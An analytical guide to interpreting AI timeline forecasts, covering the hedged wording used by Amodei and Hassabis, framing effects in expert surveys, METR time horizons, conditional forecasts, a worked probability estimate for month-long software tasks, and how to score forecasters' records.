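| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | "considerably further out" |

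The 2026 essay also uses some probability language. Although Amodei wrote that nothing in it was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", a few paragraphs later he gave powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and a "very strong chance" of arriving in the next few. Those phrases are vague, but they show that he thinks arrival is more likely within the longer period and that the next two years are well worth planning for.

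Journalists reported the forecast in Amodei's essay with different degrees of certainty. On January 27, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the essay, AI that matches all humans "will arrive within the next two years", which turns the essay's "decent chance" into a certainty. The article also suggested that this might be his most explicit prediction yet. Another Fortune article that day stayed close to the original, saying that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) traced Amodei's concerns to a "strong belief" about what will happen "within a year or two".

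Careful note-takers make the same substitutions. Glenn Lockwood's online notes on AGI cite the 2024 essay for the claim that Amodei "expects superintelligence 'as early as 2026'". The quoted date is accurate, but "expects" is stronger than Amodei's "could", and "superintelligence" is a different milestone from the one he defined.

### Greenblatt's attempt to test the claim

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to turn Anthropic's statements into a testable prediction, but he had to supply most of the details himself.

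For the milestone, he inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI would be able to fully or almost fully automate AI research, among other things. For the date, he decided the prediction would be clearly false if AI systems obviously lacked all of these abilities at the start of July 2027. The probability was harder to infer. He thought "we expect" suggested more than 50% and "could" suggested a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He settled on about 50% by early 2027 as a working assumption.

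Greenblatt's own estimate was about 6%, mainly because the prediction required much faster progress than measured trends implied. He also expected a gap between AI that can do all the engineering inside an AI company and AI that meets Amodei's full description. He still called 6% "very concerning" for a technology of this kind, and he gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

The word "could" fits both Anthropic's supposed 50% and Greenblatt's 6%. If powerful AI arrives on time, the outcome will favor Anthropic's estimate by about 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome will favor Greenblatt's by only about 2 to 1, because he gave that result a 94% chance and Anthropic's estimate gave it 50%. Greenblatt likewise warned readers not to conclude too much from one failed forecast at 50%.

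To avoid waiting until 2027, he worked backward from an arrival in March of that year to what AI would have to be able to do at earlier dates. He said he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as productive and usually completing tasks that take people several weeks. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so these milestones were his reconstruction of what the company ought to expect.

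In late 2026 the July 2027 deadline is more than six months away, and the prediction as Greenblatt worded it remains open. The period that Anthropic named has begun. If it ends without powerful AI, the web summary's "we expect" will have been wrong, but the filing's "could emerge as soon as" probably will not have been.

### One interview, several verbs

In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal Magazine published a profile of Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. Within two days, news sites had described the change in at least three ways.

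Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) used "could" in the headline. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) used "expects". In Brazil, Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) used "prevê" (predicts). The French site 24matins wrote in the headline of *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) that Hassabis predicts AGI from as early as 2028, but in the line below that he thinks AGI "pourrait" (could) arrive then.

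An official who saw "could" might treat the story as another claim about what is possible, while one who saw "predicts" might tell a minister that a Nobel laureate now thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2028. Tom's Guide and The Free Press Journal quote him on timing as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". These quotes show that he now expects AGI sooner than he did before, but they don't include a probability.

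The headlines also use the early end of Hassabis's range. Two to three years from late October 2026 runs from late October 2028 to late October 2029. If the probability were spread evenly over that year, only about a fifth of it would fall before the end of 2028. Hassabis was surely speaking in round numbers, so the exact fraction isn't reliable. But "by 2028" and "in two to three years" are different forecasts, and the experiments suggest why a writer would find the first more interesting.

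Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü* reports, in Turkish, that Hassabis said in an earlier interview that the chance of reaching AGI in the next five to ten years was perhaps 50%. It is unclear whether he meant 50% by the fifth year or by the tenth. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he spoke on a podcast of a "very good chance" within five years.

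At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI was "5 to 10 years away" and did not attach a probability. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) contrasts this with a talk a few months later, in which he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI forecasts, agrees with the slower version and thinks AGI will not come this decade. Hassabis may well have changed his mind. But if at Davos he still meant what he had told an earlier interviewer, that AGI had about an even chance of arriving in 5 to 10 years, then anyone who heard the range as almost certain misread him. It is now also unclear whether "two to three years" means near certainty or about an even chance.

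### Why the wording changes

Some speakers say openly that they want to wake people up. Amodei wrote that his 2026 essay was an attempt to "jolt people awake". Hassabis, according to Tom's Guide, acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Their forecasts can still be sincere, since a person who sees a 20% chance of an enormous change within two years has good reason to mention it often. But speakers who want to wake people up also have a reason to lead with the earliest date, and an audience may respond more strongly to 50% than to 20%.

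Commercial interest can work in the same direction, because a warning that a company's product could soon outperform Nobel Prize winners also advertises the product. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic was looking for investors when Amodei published his 2024 essay. In the March 2025 filing, Anthropic asked the government for more energy for AI and much wider use of AI in federal agencies, requests that look more pressing if powerful AI is close.

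*Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen, 2012) tested claims about products such as cosmetics and drugs. People generally found it more persuasive to hear that a product "can" have a benefit than to hear how often it does. They were also less put off by hearing that side effects "can" occur than by hearing how often they do. If AI claims work in the same way, a company gains by avoiding numbers when it describes either benefits or risks.

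None of this shows that any particular forecast was a sales pitch. The same filing asked the government to build up its capacity to test AI models for security risks, including models like Anthropic's own. At Davos, Hassabis objected to turning AGI into a marketing term, and he gave a later date than many of his competitors. People who forecast short timelines also favor different policies. Amodei wants some regulation soon, while Hassabis, who gave a timeline of two to three years, told the magazine that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

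Speakers also use "could" out of caution. Someone without a defensible number is being honest when they say only that an outcome is not ruled out, and Amodei says plainly in both of his essays that he may be wrong about the speed of progress. The caution is easy to lose because it usually sits in a separate clause, which an editor can delete without making the sentence ungrammatical.

Much of the change may just be editing. Anthropic's web summary compresses a long filing into a single page, so its writer had to fit the timeline into one line. Headline writers have even less room, and "predicts" is shorter than "thinks it could happen, but gives no probability". Still, lack of space is rarely a complete excuse. The Decoder's headline on the 2024 essay reported in fifteen words that Amodei thought AGI possible in 2026 and that he said it could take much longer.

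## Setting the milestone and estimating its probability

A probability is of little use to an official if the forecaster has a different event in mind. In a 2025 speech, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the Commission used to think AI would "approach human reasoning" only around 2050 and now expected this "already next year". People could argue for years about whether AI had "approached" human reasoning. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes the speech but gives 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier, as a plausible window for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because they may refer to different milestones.

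A forecaster has to specify the task, the success rate, the date and any conditions for a probability to have a definite meaning. The forecaster also has to say whether the milestone is AI being able to do the task or people actually using AI to do it. Changing any of these can move a forecast by years, and in one survey, describing the task differently moved the forecast by decades.

### The task and the wording of the question

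The best evidence on wording comes from the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the questions as nearly identical from round to round, so changes in the answers mostly reflect changes in opinion or in who replied.

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about "full automation of labor", which arrives when every occupation could be fully automated. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the pooled forecast was a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and a 50% chance of reaching the second by 2116.

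The researchers put full automation of labor 69 years after the date when machines can do every task, but the two dates ought to be close together. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. If anything, full automation of labor should come first, because some tasks don't belong to any occupation.

Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*, which is about feasibility, so deployment shouldn't explain the gap. Perhaps people think of particular jobs that look hard to automate when asked about whole occupations, but not when asked about "every task." Two ministers could be briefed on the same survey, and one could hear "AI researchers expect this around 2047" while the other hears "not until the next century."

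The survey also varied the question format. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, while others gave the probability that it would arrive within set numbers of years. Someone with a settled forecast distribution should give matching answers, because both sets of answers are points on the same cumulative curve. But people tend to give later dates when the question fixes the years. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects of this kind can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the milestone's definition stays the same.

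An official can check for this by asking both questions. The forecaster of the imaginary milestone M should answer "50%" to "How likely is M by the end of 2030?" and "2030" to "By what year is M as likely as not?" A forecaster whose answers don't match may not have a settled view yet, and the gap between the answers is a rough guide to how far to trust either.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042, and the date for automating all occupations to 2098. The gap between them was still 56 years. The researchers say they don't know why it is so large, though definitions and question wording may contribute.

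Researchers answered the newest survey in the series in December 2024, so none of them had seen the models of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10% and analyzed 1,580 replies. It thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it found researchers' names.

That matters because researchers inside and outside the companies give different answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The participants agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

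Under a looser definition, some researchers may say a milestone has already been reached. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about an AGI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. No respondent could have said that machines that beat humans at *every* task already existed. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough.

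### The success rate

Even a well-defined task needs a success rate, because AI systems often complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A *time horizon* combines task length with a success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and its tasks come from software work.

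To calculate a horizon, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and times skilled people on the same tasks. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter, since models succeed less often as tasks get longer.

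A model's 50% and 80% horizons can differ greatly. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). A briefer could truthfully say that the model handled "tasks of almost five hours" or "tasks of about half an hour", depending on which horizon they used.

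The official should choose the success rate based on the use that worries them. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% figure because it doesn't measure reliable performance, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. He is right for many uses. A tax office, for example, could not use a system that got half of its assessments wrong. But some users can try again, such as an attacker who needs only one working break-in and can tell when it has worked. If each attempt has a 50% chance and the attempts are independent, the attacker would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

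A forecaster can also fix the task length and predict the success rate. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US labor market, using experienced workers to grade the models' output. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, the best models will complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88–97% of the time by 2030.

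The figure "88–97% by 2030" is a predicted success rate on text tasks at the lowest acceptable quality. It could be misread as the probability that AI automates office work by 2030. The paper's summary gives no probability that the trends will continue.

The choice of tasks matters here too. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, had a 50% horizon of 40 minutes on METR's software tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that models from half a year earlier succeeded more than half the time on tasks twice that long. It is easier to write text that workers will accept as adequate than code that passes an automatic test of whether it runs.

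### Ability, use and date

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people tend to merge under the word "timeline". An AI system first becomes capable of something, then organizations deploy it, and later society changes as a result. Each stage can lag the one before it by years, and different officials need forecasts of different stages. A security agency may have to act once a capability exists anywhere, while a labor ministry can wait for signs of deployment.

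The stages are easy to confuse in AI coding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision was much lower, at 26% in August. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a stricter milestone, the *Automated Coder*, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "AI has automated coding at Anthropic" might refer to any of the three. The third is also hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on what a company would choose if it had to.

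A date can also be ambiguous. "By 2028" may mean by the start or the end of the year, and a model may exist inside a company for months before the public can use it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, while Anthropic's published figure was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models.

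Finally, someone has to decide whether the milestone has been reached. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, settles some questions by asking the panel. In one early round, it asked members to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI progress by 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, but an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario and still believe rapid progress is very unlikely. After a critic objected, the institute changed the wording to say that experts expect 23% of panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario.

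### Conditions

Many forecasts are *conditional*, meaning they hold only if something else is true. The AI Impacts question about high-level machine intelligence assumed that science would continue undisrupted, so its 2047 date did not account for a major war or a worldwide ban on AI research. Conditional forecasts are useful, but a reader who ignores the condition will usually get the probability wrong.

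If a forecast's median year assumes that the milestone will be reached by some later date, the unconditional probability of reaching it by the median year is below 50%. For its latest AGI forecast, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50% = 40%, which is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two sets of answers. A briefing that says "experts give AGI an even chance by 2050" overstates the forecast by about ten percentage points.

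Forecasts of the next few years often assume that nobody slows AI down. In November 2026, AI Futures Project forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher*, able to take over AI research, would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes the forecast and puts his own estimate somewhat below 50%. AI Futures Project also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

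To use that second forecast, an official needs a view on the condition. Suppose the official takes 50%, the middle of the team's range, as the chance without a slowdown. The official also thinks that a substantial slowdown has a 25% chance of happening and would cut the chance of arrival to 10%. The overall probability is then:

(75% × 50%) + (25% × 10%) = 40%

Developers' pauses in 2026 show that a slowdown is a real possibility. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described stopping part of its training for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned training run until August 28. AP reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, quotes a Bloomberg Economics analyst who wrote that safety was becoming a more immediate constraint on developing leading models.

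Some forecasts estimate how fast AI could advance if every company moved as fast as technically possible. That condition no longer describes what the companies are doing, and these forecasts can't be compared directly with unconditional ones, which already allow for pauses. But the pauses so far have been short. A two-week delay hardly matters to a forecast for 2030, and METR found that Anthropic was still improving its models in October at about twice its earlier pace. AI Futures Project doesn't specify in its condition how long a pause must be to count as "substantial", so it and its critics may disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast failed.

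A large enough slowdown would matter far more than most disagreements about technology. AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in 2026, describes governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, but the ten-year difference comes entirely from whether governments intervene.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they describe, which Sarma and colleagues call *reflexivity*. Members of the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause alongside their November forecast. If governments listen, the superhuman researcher may not arrive in 2027, and the forecast will look wrong partly because people believed it. Forecasts can also hasten an outcome, since investors who expect AGI soon may pay for chips that speed its development.

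Reflexivity can mislead policymakers because a forecast may already assume the policy they are deciding on. Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous capability only a 20% chance by 2028, mainly because they expect the government to restrict training. An official who sees this number and decides that restrictions are unnecessary has removed the main reason the estimate was low. The official should ask for two forecasts, one with the policy and one without it, because the 20% alone doesn't show whether a particular decision would change the odds. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a similar reason.

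### Current forecasts side by side

The table lists some of the latest forecasts and the details that make them hard to compare. The Metaculus dates come from its question list of July 26, 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | What they give | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
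| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| Hassabis of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AGI | "2–3 years", no probability | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | Median October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
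| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

The dates in the table range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are for different milestones rather than a single one called "AGI". Metaculus has two questions with "general" in the name, and their medians are four years apart. An AI could take over AI research without being able to drive a truck, but the AI Impacts milestone covers every task, including physical ones.

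Differences in definition don't explain the whole gap between forecasts. AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI to match top human experts, so it is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's. Yet AI Futures Project gives its milestone about an even chance before 2028, while the institute's experts give theirs about 40% by 2050. The slowdown condition accounts for some of the gap. The dates of the forecasts may too, since the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, but Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was 2030 even before that report. The forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve, and an official who has aligned the definitions can ask them why.

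### A worked estimate

An official who has no suitable forecast can make a rough one from a measured trend. The example below illustrates the method, and its weights are judgments that a reader may want to change.

The question is when an AI model will complete a software task that takes a skilled person 167 hours, about a month of full-time work (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). The starting point is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026 and estimated to have a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours".

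The horizon must double about 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to 167 (log₂(167 ÷ 16)). The date depends on how long each doubling takes. METR (2026) estimated 89 days from models released since 2024 and about 196 days from the whole series since 2019. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's two lead forecasters estimated 4 and 4.5 months. Counting from April 1, 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in May 2027 if every 4 months, and in January 2028 if every 196 days.

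At 80% success, the model's horizon was only about 3.1 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about 5.8 doublings, which moves the three dates to August 2027, March 2028 and May 2029. A chart by the writer and technologist Ramez Naam gives 4 hours for the same model, and using that figure would make these dates one to two and a half months earlier.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the calculation is less precise than it looks. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and the best models now solve most of the tasks it has. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom,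 so the uncertainty about one existing model is larger than the entire increase being forecast.

"At least 16 hours" is also a lower bound. If the true figure was 32 hours, every 50% date comes one doubling time earlier. The current tasks can't measure a 167-hour horizon, so January 2027 could pass without anyone knowing whether the milestone had been reached. A forecaster who wanted to be held to this prediction would have to name a new test.

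### Weighting the rates

The next step is to decide how likely each doubling time is. METR's November report supports the faster ones. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80% of the acceleration. If this acceleration cut a 4-month doubling time to 2 months, the 50% date would be October 2026, which has already passed. A faster rate than any in this example is therefore conceivable.

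The report warrants caution because, according to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR thinks its comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months but said it was not confident of this. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from earlier in the year, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a recent training method, takes up a sizable share of computing power and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in a report for governments by more than 100 experts, call it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, but they do not say in their summary which is most likely.

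A later estimate provides a partial check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. Todd uses Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest models can now do tasks of 30–40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it fits the 196-day rate, which predicts about 36 hours by mid-November 2026. If it is an 80% horizon, it is well above even the 89-day rate, which predicts about 18 hours.

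This illustration gives the 89-day rate a weight of 35%, the 4-month rate 45% and the 196-day rate 20%. The slowest rate gets the least weight because it includes several years before the current methods. The *weighted median* is the date at which the running total of the weights passes 50%. Here it is the date given by the 4-month rate, which is May 2027 at 50% success and March 2028 at 80%. The 80% date is close to the extrapolation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which tentatively suggests that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

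### From test tasks to real work

All these dates are for test tasks, which are easier than most jobs in some ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers.

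Naam has tried to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. He calculates that models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A model that starts at 16 minutes in mid-October 2026 needs about 9.3 doublings to reach 167 hours. The table lists the resulting dates alongside the earlier ones.

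| Doubling time | Weight | 50% success on tests | 80% success on tests | 80% success on real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 35% | January 2027 | August 2027 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | 45% | May 2027 | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 196 days | 20% | January 2028 | May 2029 | October 2031 |

The dates in the last column could be too early or too late. Naam finds that real-work horizons at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict, which would make the dates later. But METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, so part of the gap comes from how the two sources time humans. If a 167-hour METR task would take an expert 17 hours, real-work horizons would reach it at the 4-month rate in October 2028, about a year earlier than the date in the table.

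The illustration gives half the weight to the gap closing, in which case the 80% test dates also hold for real work, and half to the gap staying as it is. It then sets aside 15% for everything the trend leaves out, such as a long deliberate slowdown, a shortage of chips or a kind of task that current methods never master. The result is a rough forecast distribution for when AI will complete month-long software tasks in real work 80% of the time.

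| By | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| August 2027 | 15% |
| March 2028 | 34% |
| January 2029 | 49% |
| May 2029 | 57% |
| November 2029 | 77% |
| October 2031 | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% |

The median is around the first half of 2029. The jumps between rows come from using only three growth rates, and a more careful forecaster would spread the probability over the months between them. The median also depends on the weights, and moves to November 2029 if the gap between tests and real work has a 75% chance of persisting.

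A speaker who says that AI "could" do a month of software work by August 2027 is reporting the first row of this table, which has a probability of 15%, while one who says it will "likely" happen by the first half of 2029 is reporting the median. Someone who uses the 50% test result instead can say that AI "could" do a month's work by January 2027. That is more than two years before the median, and about seven months of the difference come from accepting a system that fails half the time on a test.

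## Checking a forecaster's record

One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. The worked estimate above gives AI a 15% chance of reliably doing month-long software tasks by August 2027. If AI can do this by then, the estimate may have been too low, or it may have been right and the less likely outcome happened. To judge a forecaster, an official needs many of that person's forecasts, each with a probability and a date, and the results of all of them.

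### Scoring a forecast

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance, about thirty of them happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be much use. Suppose two forecasters each estimate the chance that twenty milestones will arrive on time, and ten do. The first gave every milestone a 50% chance. The second gave ten milestones a 90% chance, and nine of those arrived on time. The second gave the other ten a 10% chance, and one of those did. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second could have told an official which milestones to prepare for.

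The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and informativeness. For a yes-or-no question it is:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
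| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| "It is possible" | No score | No score |

Someone who says only "it is possible" has given no number to put into the formula, and can later claim to have meant the number in whichever row of the table looks best.

Over the twenty milestones, the forecaster who always said 50% averages 0.25 and the other 0.09. The formula also discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 10% and 0.30 by saying 60%.

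Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. Comparing forecasters with a simple rule also helps. In 2022, 169 experts and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. Individual participants were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending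 the trend.

### Ranges and small samples

Forecasters often give ranges. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about eight in ten of them contain the outcome. If only five in ten do, the forecaster is overconfident.

A very wide range is easy to get right. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each author's forecast of when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland's range is more likely to include the actual date, but Kokotajlo's, if right, would be more useful to someone planning a budget. Both forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible, so a serious slowdown would make them hard to score.

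A forecaster's record can mislead when only a handful of questions have resolved. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, whose estimate of current time horizons appeared in the previous section, reviewed his own record in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals and two missed. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of the five right 26% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time would get at least four right 19% of the time. With fifty questions, a calibrated forecaster would get 60% or fewer right only about once in a thousand tries.

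When a forecaster's record is short, a single question can change the score a lot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers an AI Digest survey of 421 people. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for a type of danger during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. If OpenAI had not raised the weapons level, the same forecasts would have averaged 0.12. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

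Many published scorecards only count hits and misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few forecasters are this candid, but readers can't tell from the count whether the forecasts were well calibrated. A 48% hit rate would show excellent calibration if the report had given each forecast a 50% chance, but severe overconfidence if it had given each one 90%.

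Other scorecards give credit before the outcome is known. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, so only the wrong one is settled. But the grader stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the scorecard much easier to check.

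### The record since 2022

Todd concludes that AI progressed faster over the previous 18 months than almost everyone expected. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated its progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The 2022 tournament supports his view of superforecasters. Participants estimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had assigned a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. Across all four questions, experts assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

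The table adds newer forecasts from Todd, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The benchmark figures are for the best AI system at the time.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest survey) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest survey) | 80.9% |
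| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest survey) | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% (panel's experts) | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (panel's experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
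| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | 0.6% |

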